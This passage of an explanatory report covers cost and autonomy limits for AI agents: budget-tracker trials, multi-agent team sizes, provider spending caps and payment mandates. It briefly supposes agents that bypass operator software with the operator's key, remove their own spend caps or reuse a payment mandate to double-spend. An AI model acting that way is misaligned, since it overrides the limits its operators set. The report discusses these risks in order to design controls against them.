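Budget Tracker's advice, such as to begin with several varied searches, might improve an agent's work even if the agent had no budget. One version in the placebo trial told the agent to plan its work and stay within the cap, but didn't explain how. The models also differ. Qwen3-Coder 30B ran in a compressed form on ordinary processors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be better at using information about its budget.

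Finally, Liu's group had no placebo. The 2-point gain on BrowseComp is smaller than the effect of one irrelevant sentence in the other trial, so it is weak evidence that the budget figures themselves helped. The 18.6-point gain on software issues is much harder to dismiss this way, but it could still come from the advice rather than the figures.

### An experiment that would decide

The decisive experiment would use one strong model on long software tasks, with the same enforced cap throughout, and vary only the text the agent receives:

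- no added text
- irrelevant text of the same length, inserted equally often
- the remaining budget, without advice
- the advice, without the remaining budget
- both the budget and the advice

If the third version beat the second, that would show the information itself is useful. If the fourth did as well as the fifth, the advice alone would explain the tracker's success. Running each version with a cap on tool calls, then with a token cap of about the same value, would show whether the unit matters. Testing several cap sizes would show whether the benefit disappears when the agent has too little room to plan.

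Nabi and colleagues have prepared part of this, a repeat of their five conditions on 40 to 60 issues from real software projects. If results vary about as much as in the first trial, 50 issues with four runs each would measure the effect to within roughly 6 points. That would be enough to detect a gain as large as the tracker's 18.6 points on software, but not one as small as its 2 points on BrowseComp. They had planned to use a leading commercial model for their main test but had no money for it.

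### Other results on budgets and stopping

Some evidence suggests that budget control helps certain agents much more than others. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) describes a separate controller that decides at each step whether the agent should search, split up the question or answer. In tests with three models, four sets of questions and four budget levels, the benefits were "useful but not uniform", and a larger budget didn't always improve the results. The controller also couldn't correct a search that had gone in the wrong direction.

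Agents can also stop too soon. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their own abilities into programs that use few resources, while staying within a token budget. Some did substantially better without an enforced budget, so the cap had kept them from finishing work. But in 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent declared itself finished with budget left. One read a file through a tool that truncated its output, ignored the truncation warning, and submitted 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped it.

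Anthropic offers its token countdown on models, including Claude Fable 5, that are much stronger than the one in the placebo trial. It is still unknown whether the countdown would work better than an irrelevant message of the same length on these models.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

A model may ignore its budget because its training never rewarded it for taking the budget into account. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, tested this on two small Qwen3.5 models. The agents wrote Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps. Before every turn, they saw their total and remaining budget in steps, tokens or tool calls.

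Even when the models could see their 36-step budget, the larger one finished only 37% of its tasks correctly within it before this training, and the smaller one 19%. Ordinary training, which rewards success however many steps it takes, improved these results but still left the agents poor at keeping to their limits.

Lamb and colleagues then compared different ways of rewarding an agent that overspends. The last column shows how far, on average, each method fell short of the best one at each budget. It includes tests in a simple grid world.

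| What happens when the agent exceeds its budget in training | Average shortfall in tasks solved within budget |
|---|---|
| The program stops the attempt | 7.6 points |
| The attempt continues but earns nothing | 3.3 points |
| The attempt continues and earns a penalty of −1, even if it succeeds | 6.0 points |
| The penalty depends on how often and how far the agent overspends | 2.9 points |

Stopping attempts at the limit gave the worst result of these four. An attempt that continues past the limit gives the training process more to learn from but takes more computing. Agents trained with the fixed penalty generally kept to their budgets most often but solved fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

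The trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when the prompt stated a larger budget, especially on hard tasks. With a budget of 10 steps, they made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents with ordinary training made about one call per step whatever the budget. The trained agents' behavior carried over to budgets that hadn't appeared in training and, for step limits, to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

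The same trained model behaved differently when only the budget number changed. This is better evidence that agents can use budget information than a comparison of two prompts, but it doesn't settle whether larger models need such training. The study also trained a separate model for each resource, so no model had to balance tokens against tool calls.

Forecasting responds less well to training. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the box-pushing puzzles, and its accuracy in judging whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But the cost ranges it predicted contained the true figure only 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Similar models kept 17% to 36% of their score when moved to a different kind of task.

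None of the training methods that Lamb and colleagues tried made agents keep to every budget. An operator who must prevent overruns still has to enforce the cap from outside the agent. The training can then reduce how much unfinished work the cap cuts off.

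## How many agents a fixed budget supports

An operator can give a whole budget to one agent or divide it among several. Several agents can work at the same time and check one another, but each gets a smaller share and spends part of it on messages. Coordination overhead is the extra resources a group uses compared with one agent on the same task.

### Four limits on a group

An operator can limit how many agents a group has, how many levels of delegation it allows, who may message whom, and how many rounds of messages they exchange.

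A limit on how many sub-agents each agent may start does little to limit the total number of agents unless the levels of delegation are also limited. If every agent may start five others, an orchestrator has 5 agents under it after one level of delegation, 30 after two, and 155 after three.

The number of messages depends on how the agents are arranged. Independent agents only send their results to a program that combines them. In a centralised group, agents communicate only with an orchestrator. In a fully connected group, every agent messages every other agent. In a mixed group, agents communicate with an orchestrator and send some messages directly to each other.

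Suppose each group works for three rounds. In every round, an orchestrator sends each agent an instruction and gets a reply, and each agent in the mixed group also messages one other agent. The agent counts in the table exclude the orchestrator.

| Arrangement | Messages among *n* agents | Four agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | *n* | 4 | 8 |
| Centralised | 3 × 2*n* | 24 | 48 |
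| Mixed | 3 × 3*n* | 36 | 72 |
| Fully connected | 3 × *n*(*n* − 1) | 36 | 168 |

Providers charge for reading these messages as well as for writing them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the cost of a debate, in which agents answer a question and then revise their answers after reading everyone else's:

tokens = *nT*(*q* + *a*) + (*T* − 1)*n*(*n* − 1)*a*

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *q* the length of the question and *a* the length of an answer. With a question of 1,000 tokens, answers of 500 and three rounds, a debate uses 30,000 tokens with four agents and 92,000 with eight. One agent answering alone uses 1,500, so the larger debate uses as many tokens as 61 separate answers. If agents reread all the earlier rounds, the number of tokens also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

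### One agent against teams on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, compares one agent with all four kinds of team. The first version, published in December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. A later version covered 260. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the arrangement called for one, and every configuration used the same tools and task instructions.

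The last two columns show how much a team's success rate differed from one agent's, as a percentage of the one agent's rate.

| Task | One agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
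| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Using a team raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Fully connected teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all tasks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are separate. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads official filings and a third studies the effect on operations. Crafting an item, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the ingredients and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

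The independent teams were also at a disadvantage because a program joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so any agent's mistake went into the result.

Kim and colleagues measure overhead in turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response:

overhead = (team's turns − one agent's turns) / one agent's turns

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns | Overhead | Error amplification |
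|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Fully connected | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Mixed | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The error amplification of 17.2 estimates, from records of the runs, how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. They failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The ranking still makes sense, since an orchestrator can catch a sub-agent's mistake before it reaches the final answer.

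Some of the paper's figures cast doubt on its claim that every configuration had the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Single agents and centralised teams had nearly equal success rates, but single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. If the teams did have larger budgets, their gains are less impressive and their losses are worse than they look.

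### Where the limit of three or four agents comes from

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns a group takes:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, so adding agents to a fixed budget leaves fewer tokens for each turn. The table applies the curve to the study's budget of 4,800 tokens and to a budget of a million tokens, roughly what coding agents used on a software issue in 2025.

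| Agents | Predicted turns | Tokens per turn from 4,800 | Tokens per turn from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 204 | 42,400 |
| 4 | 36 | 132 | 27,500 |
| 8 | 109 | 44 | 9,200 |

Forty-four tokens is about thirty words, too few for much reasoning. This is why Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent reasons much worse when there are more than three or four agents. But with a million tokens, even eight agents would have plenty for each turn. On this curve, ten times the budget supports nearly four times as many agents with the same number of tokens per turn.

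The evidence for the curve is weak. The main experiments used teams of three, so the curve mostly reflects differences between arrangements rather than team sizes. Kim and colleagues also tested one to nine agents directly on two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's centralised team gained little beyond five. The limit of three or four is therefore a calculation for a very tight budget, and the direct test didn't find a peak there for both models.

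### Eight agents for web development

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) reports that the best number of agents is about eight. Wu, Liang and Hu had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on why adding programmers can slow a project.

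Wu and colleagues divided the total number of tokens by the number of agents for each team size, and called the size with the fewest tokens per agent the optimum. The optimum was six agents for the cinema-booking application and about eight for the other seven applications.

However, the total kept rising as teams grew. A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose an application needs 64,000 tokens of work regardless of the number of agents, each agent adds 5,000 tokens of instructions, and coordination adds 1,000 tokens times the square of the number of agents.

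| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 168,000 | 21,000 |
| 16 | 400,000 | 25,000 |

The average cost per agent is lowest with eight agents, because the cost of the fixed work is divided among more of them. Beyond eight, added coordination costs outweigh that saving. But the operator pays the total, and eight agents cost 2.4 times as much as one. If one agent and eight agents would both finish the application, one is the better value.

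Eight agents could still use fewer tokens per finished application than one agent if they succeeded much more often. If one agent finished 30% of its applications and eight finished 90%, a finished application would take about 233,000 tokens with one agent and 187,000 with eight. Wu and colleagues' scaling experiment doesn't include completion rates, so it can't show whether this happens.

They did measure completion in a separate test of their own system, in which a coordinator directs specialised agents. Over five applications, it completed an average of 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older framework for teams of agents, but used four times as many tokens. It completed 85.7% compared with 82.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code, with similar token use, but took a third longer. None of these comparisons varied the number of agents.

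The two studies' numbers don't conflict, because Kim and colleagues used a fixed token total and Wu and colleagues used one that grew with the team. With a fixed total, tokens per agent fall each time the operator adds an agent, so the largest team would always score best on Wu and colleagues' measure. Neither study found the team size with the lowest cost per finished task.

### Choosing a team for a task

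Kim and colleagues' most reliable finding is that the better a single agent already does, the less a team adds. They estimate that more agents are unlikely to help once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. This threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software and command-line work. Exceptions include the fully connected teams that improved on a single agent's 62.9% in office tasks. The 45% figure is also uncertain because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that could be zero. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

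A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests why such a threshold might exist. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 20% of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10% of those that are right. A group in which half the agents are right rises to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. Both move towards the point where the two effects balance:

balance = corrected / (corrected + misled) = 0.20 / 0.30 = 67%

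Discussion helps groups that start below this point and harms those that start above it. Real agents behave less regularly, because an agent's chance of changing its answer depends on how many others disagree.

Even when a team beats one agent, communication may not be the reason. Several agents make several attempts, and an operator can get those without any messages by asking one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, including Kim and colleagues', and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of these, the lead disappeared when the opponent was a vote among several independent answers. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and a vote among five was right 74.7% of the time. When five agents went on to debate their answers, accuracy was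 only 71.5%. The debate cost more than the vote and did worse. (Most of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so they don't represent the whole field.)

*PACE* identifies three situations in which communication can add something that repeated attempts can't: when the agents have different information, when an outside check such as a test suite can accept or reject their changes, and when different models make different mistakes.

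Agents benefit from having different information only if they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, different parts of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. In only 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the facts that it alone had. A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens instead of 23,604. Stronger models may share information better, but when everything fits in one agent's context, splitting it up is a poor use of the budget.

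A designer can therefore start with one agent and measure its success. If it does badly on a task with separable parts, such as financial research, a small centralised team is worth trying. If each step depends on the last, giving the one agent a larger budget is safer. A fair test always compares the team with one agent, or a vote, using the same number of tokens.

Letting a formula make this choice for a new model would be unwise. Kim and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. But for three newer models doing web research, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it wrongly predicted each time that a mixed team would be best.

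### Teams of up to 128 agents

In a debate, the amount each agent reads grows with the number of agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tests a way to prevent this. Agents publish short notes in a shared store, citing the earlier notes they used, and search the store when they need something. Each search returns a limited number of notes, ranked by relevance and by how often other notes cite them, so an agent reads the same amount per search with four agents as with a hundred.

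In web research with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, token use per question rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million when debating teams grew from 2 agents to 16, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. With the shared store, accuracy rose from 38.1% for 1 agent to 65.3% for 16. Agents reused one another's findings, so 8 agents took only 5.4 times as many turns as 1.

Kim and colleagues used the same collection of web-research questions, BrowseComp-Plus, with a stated budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. Eight of Qi's agents used about 20 million tokens per question. The two papers may count tokens differently, but the large gap helps explain why Kim's group found a limit at a few agents while Qi's still saw gains at sixteen.

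Adding agents helped more on some tasks than on others. Qi and colleagues' theorem-proving teams made most of their progress by 16 agents and levelled off just below 60%. Their teams searching software manuals for contradictions improved with every doubling, finding 29.4% of contradictions with 16 agents and 50.9% with 128, which is less than twice as many contradictions for eight times as many agents. Using the larger team may be worthwhile when a missed contradiction is expensive, but it is a poor return on a tight budget.

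Other 2026 results are less encouraging. *Silo-Bench* gave teams of 2 to 100 agents up to 100 rounds of communication, and found that the models it tested largely could not coordinate in teams of 50 or more. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

Operators also can't assume that forty agents will behave like the four they tested. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its individual preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to group size.

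### What current products allow

By default, some current products let an agent run only a few sub-agents at once. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its Codex coding agent, gives a default of six agent threads open at once and one level of delegation, so the main agent can start sub-agents but they can't start their own. Users can change both settings. In one of OpenAI's examples, three agents review a proposed change to a program: one explores the code, one looks for faults and one checks the documentation.

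OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, limits each agent to five active sub-agents by default, with the stated purpose of preventing runaway fan-out. It also has a configurable limit on how many levels deep sub-agents can be nested, and agents at the lowest level don't receive the tools for starting others.

Agent teams, whose members message one another directly, are off by default in Claude Code. Anthropic advises users to check first whether a lighter option, such as ordinary sub-agents, would be enough. Even unused sub-agents take up space in the main agent's context, because it needs a description of each. Claude Code warns users when the descriptions of their own sub-agents exceed 15,000 tokens in total.

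A limit on how many agents can be active at once works more like a rate limit than a budget. If the limit is six and each sub-agent finishes in ten minutes, 36 can run in an hour and 864 in a day. An operator still needs a cap on the agents' total spending.

### Whether fewer messages mean more control

Restricting communication lowers cost and can keep one agent's mistake from spreading to the others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer general-knowledge and reasoning questions. All five agreed on a wrong answer 2.4% of the time when they answered independently and 16.4% of the time after a debate. Disagreement is a useful warning, and an operator who has a person review only disputed answers would miss these unanimous mistakes.

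But messages also carry corrections. Kim and colleagues recorded how often different kinds of error appeared under each arrangement.

| Error | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | None | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

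Independent agents had no misunderstandings, but they made the other errors about as often as a single agent did. Centralised teams had a few misunderstandings but far fewer omissions. In mixed teams, misunderstandings reached 12.4%, so adding channels can create more problems than it prevents.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of communication more directly. They kept four agents and the shared store but let each agent read only its own notes. The success rate fell from 55.1% to 46.8% in web research and from 80.0% to 71.6% on software issues. They held the number of agents constant rather than the number of tokens, but the results suggest that banning communication would have removed useful work along with the errors.

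Sending everything through one orchestrator makes a team easier to supervise, but the team then depends on that agent. When Qi and colleagues made each agent randomly miss one step in five, a system with a central coordinator lost more than half its score. Teams using the shared store kept working because the other agents could still read an absent agent's notes.

When agents communicate may matter more than how many messages they send. If they answer before seeing one another's work, the program can record any disagreement and then let them discuss it. An operator can also set separate limits on messages and actions, so that sub-agents can criticise one another's work but only the orchestrator can start new agents or spend money.

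## Spending caps set by cloud, model and payment providers

Most of the limits described so far depend on software that the operator runs. As Khan pointed out, an agent with the operator's access key can bypass that software by calling the model's provider directly. The provider still counts those calls because it bills for them, and it can refuse further calls no matter which program sends them.

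A spending cap does not protect against an agent that can change it. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lets a project's owner remove the spend limit at any time, so an agent with the owner's credentials could presumably remove it too. An agent's credentials should therefore let it use the service but not edit the billing settings.

A provider's cap also usually covers a whole account or project, because the provider can't tell which task a call belongs to. Suppose a project runs 50 tasks a day at $2 each, or $3,000 a month. The monthly cap has to be higher than that, say $4,000. A single task that gets stuck on the first of the month could use up nearly all of the cap, and the project's other tasks would then stop until the next month.

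### Four providers' caps

The table compares the monthly caps described in OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's guide to its rate limits, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and AWS's guide to spend limits.

| Provider | What the cap covers | What happens at the cap | Delay | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or one project | Requests return an error | A little extra use can get through | Available, but the customer has to turn it on |
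| Anthropic | An organisation or one workspace (a subdivision of it) | Requests return an error | No figure given | Available, and most organisations also have a cap set by Anthropic |
| Google Cloud | One service within one project | New requests fail, but those already running finish | Minutes for AI services | Public preview from July 2026 |
| AWS | One project | AWS pauses the project and stops everything in it | No figure given | A limited number of customers from September 2026 |

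Even a short delay matters if an agent spends quickly. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute, so a cap with a five-minute delay would have allowed another $4,000 of spending. Google Cloud bills customers for such overruns and advises them to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. The "within minutes" figure comes from the company's announcement of the feature, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026).

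To act that fast, Google Cloud estimates costs from list prices and ignores discounts. A $500 cap would cut off a customer with a 20% discount after about $400 of real spending. The cap covers only four services, including the Gemini models, and storage or rented machines keep costing money after it takes effect. If somebody lifts the cap to restart a service, the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount.

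A spending limit on an organisation's default Anthropic workspace may not cover agents that run on Anthropic's own hosting service, but the organisation's limit does. When an organisation reaches the cap that Anthropic sets, the error has the same general type as a rate limit, which usually clears after a short wait. A program that doesn't check the detailed error code may therefore keep retrying until the next month. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that caps each developer's spending by day, week or month.

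AWS has the most drastic cap. It stops all of a project's resources, and if the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. The lowest limit a customer can choose is the greater of $20 and a conservative estimate of the project's likely spending. AWS sets this minimum so that normal variation is unlikely to trigger the cap. But high spending in the previous month raises the minimum, so a customer whose agent overspent in September apparently can't choose a low limit for October.

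### Alerts and balances that are not caps

OpenAI lets customers set a monthly spend limit, but requests fail at that amount only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Otherwise, requests continue past the limit, though OpenAI can send alerts.

OpenAI's project budgets used to work only as alerts, but some customers took them for hard limits. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one such customer set a $1 budget as a test. OpenAI sent a warning email and kept accepting calls. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI's description of the budget at the time as a "soft" threshold.

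A prepaid balance acts as a cap if nothing refills it. OpenAI, for example, refuses requests once an organisation has used up its credits. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, August 2026) describes a balance that refilled automatically. Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, paid for his coding sessions from a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. At dinner one weekend he checked his usage and found that he had spent $1,000. Many of his staff had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had no such limit.

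Without the automatic refill, Jenkins could have lost only what was in the wallet, but the refill left only the limits of his card and his provider. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, argues that an automatic refill removes the one signal that would have stopped an unattended agent, which is an empty wallet. Jenkins's agent wasn't entirely unattended, since he was working with it from his phone, and he considered such bills worth the work he got done.

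Churchill also points out that a cap applies equally to $1,000 spent making progress and $1,000 spent going in circles. His company has several models sample each running job and stop it if it isn't getting closer to finishing. He gives no figures on how often they stop a job that would have succeeded, or on what the checks cost.

### Should hard caps be the default?

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that every pay-by-use service should stop at a set amount by default. Customers could remove the cap only by ticking a clearly worded box to accept the charges. He says coding agents make it easy to start services that cost money, including for people who have never managed one, and a warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep while the service runs up thousands of dollars in charges.

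The main objection to caps is that they can take a working service offline. At the web host Vercel, visitors to a paused site see an error page. According to Vercel's *Spend Management*, raising the cap doesn't bring the site back, so the owner has to resume each project by hand. AWS designed its spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and recommends them for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable.

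Willison expects that most businesses would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He offers no evidence, and it depends on the business. A shop that takes $20,000 a day would lose more from a day offline than from a $10,000 bill, but it could opt out of the cap. A default mostly affects people who never open the settings, and many of them are trying something out and would lose little if it stopped. The case for a default cap is therefore strong for new and personal accounts, and weaker for a company whose live service already runs without one.

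Default spending caps vary by provider. Anthropic's standard tiers have default monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. OpenAI also assigns each organisation a monthly limit, but it automatically moves organisations to higher tiers as they spend more, according to its *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*. A limit set this way may be far above what the customer can afford to lose. According to Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*, workspaces have no monthly cap unless an administrator sets one.

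### Slowing down before stopping

An operator can also slow agents down before cutting them off. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The operator's system should check these budgets before every call, at a gateway outside the agent's loop, so that nobody can bypass them by manipulating the agent's prompt. As the daily budget runs low, the system allows fewer calls. It stops any task that has used too many steps or too much money. A person reviews changes that would raise costs substantially, such as a more expensive model or tool.

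Slowing a service as it nears its spending cap works better when the cause is heavy demand than when it is a fault. Suppose a service with a daily budget of $240 spends $20 an hour from midnight, so that it would run out at noon. If the system halves that rate once 80% of the budget is gone, the service slows at 9:36 am and lasts until 2:24 pm. To last until the next midnight, it would have to slow to a sixth of its normal rate, which many users would find little better than an outage. A stuck agent can still waste the whole budget after it is slowed, but somebody has more time to notice.

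AWS's spend limits include optional early steps of this kind, based on a forecast of when the project will reach its limit. About seven days before that date, AWS stops new resources from starting. It pauses idle resources at about five days and the most expensive active ones at about four. For some customers with their own fine-tuned model, pausing at this last stage means deleting the model, which they would then have to train again. The schedule suits spending that rises over days, but an agent that can use up the whole limit in an hour may leave no time for the early steps.

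### Payment mandates

Model and cloud providers cap only spending on their own services. If an agent buys a $2,000 laptop from a shop, the model's provider may bill 50 cents for tokens. Limiting the purchase itself requires a check somewhere in the payment process.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It records a user's permission in mandates, which are digitally signed statements that other parties can check. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and by what means. An "open" mandate contains conditions for a future purchase, and a "closed" one approves a specific purchase. (Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

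AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000 and won't be there to approve the purchase. It works like this:

1. The agent turns the request into conditions. The user reads them on a trusted screen, which no language model controls, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This produces the open mandates.
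2. When tickets go on sale, the agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart.
4. The company that holds the user's card details, called the credential provider, compares the payment with the conditions and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the cart with the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that cart.

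AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software, not a language model, to make these checks, so an agent can't get past them by being persuasive. The conditions can include the permitted merchants and items. According to the payments company Eco, they can also include a budget, a range of amounts, dates and how often the agent may buy. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the conditions can ask the user to come back and confirm it.

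The protocol relies on the agent to prevent double spending. The agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. An agent that broke this rule could show the same $1,000 mandate to two merchants, and each would find its own cart valid. The second payment would then be stopped only if the credential provider or card network tracked the mandate's use. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover agents that pass mandates on to other agents, so it can't yet enforce one payment budget across a team of agents.

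None of these checks can show whether a purchase is sensible. Two $490 tickets for seats behind a pillar would pass a $1,000 limit. A request for seats "near the stage" limits the purchase only if the agent has turned it into a list of acceptable tickets, and the user may approve a bad list without reading it closely. The signed mandates would help in a dispute by showing what the user approved, but AP2 leaves it to others to decide who pays.

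The standards were still unfinished in late 2026. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passwordless sign-in standards, announced that it would develop specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records what a user has authorised and is compatible with AP2. According to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, its payments group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, was still working on the specifications. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, had released a draft framework for comment.

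Companies were already testing and selling agent payments. Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*, and Visa released a new version of its agent wallet in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). But PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks didn't routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. A bank can apply a card's credit limit to an agent's payment, but it can't check the consumer's conditions if it hasn't received them. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make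 their protocols compatible, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

### Three limits and three failures

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a projector when the price falls below $400. The agent checks the shops once a day. Each check is a separate task that uses about 50 cents of model time, and nothing else has used the project this month. There are three limits:

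- a task cap of $5 of model use per check, enforced by the operator's program
- a project cap of $300 a month, enforced by the model's provider
- a payment mandate for one projector at no more than $400, checked by the credential provider and the merchant

| Failure | Task cap | Project cap | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check gets stuck on a broken page and retries at 10 cents a time | **Stops it after 50 attempts, at $5** | Would stop it at $300 | No effect, because the agent buys nothing |
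| A scheduling fault starts a check every minute instead of every day | No effect, because each check costs 50 cents | **Stops it after ten hours, at $300** | No effect, because the price hasn't fallen |
| The agent misreads an order form and tries to buy ten projectors for $3,800 | No effect, because the model use costs 50 cents | No effect, for the same reason | **Blocks the payment** |

The project cap would also have stopped the stuck check, but at sixty times the cost. When the cap stops the scheduling fault, every other agent in the project has to wait until the next month or until somebody raises the cap. A daily budget of $10, as in AWS's guidance, would have stopped the extra checks after twenty minutes and let the project resume the next morning.

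## The autonomy budget: limits on acting without a person

The three limits on the projector agent control what it can spend, but not which of its decisions a person must see before it acts. An autonomy limit restricts what an agent may do, or how long it may work, before a person must approve or take over. A looser limit saves people's time but lets more mistakes go unnoticed.

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposed in September 2026 that organisations treat autonomy as a "budgeted privilege". Each task draws on three limited resources:

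- money, which pays for tokens, tools, computing and tests
- acceptable risk, which depends on how much damage a failure could do, how far it could spread and whether anyone could undo it
- human attention, which goes into answering questions, reviewing work, approving actions and dealing with incidents

Attention is on the list because review can delay everything else. Bhati cites an observational study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, which linked the move to autonomous coding agents with 180% more saved code changes but only 30% more software releases. Bhati interprets this to mean that work now waits at later stages, such as review and testing.

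### The formula

Bhati's rule for choosing a plan is

*p*\* = the plan *p* with the highest E[*V*(*p*)] − *λC*(*p*) − *μ*E[*L*(*p*)] − *νH*(*p*)

A plan specifies things like which model to use, how many attempts to allow, which tests to run and when a person steps in. The terms are:

- E[*V*], the expected value of the finished work, which counts only if it passes every check required for that kind of change
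- *C*, the cost in money and computing
- E[*L*], the expected loss from failures, which is the chance of each failure times the damage it would do
- *H*, the human attention the plan needs
- *λ*, *μ* and *ν*, the weights the organisation puts on cost, expected loss and attention

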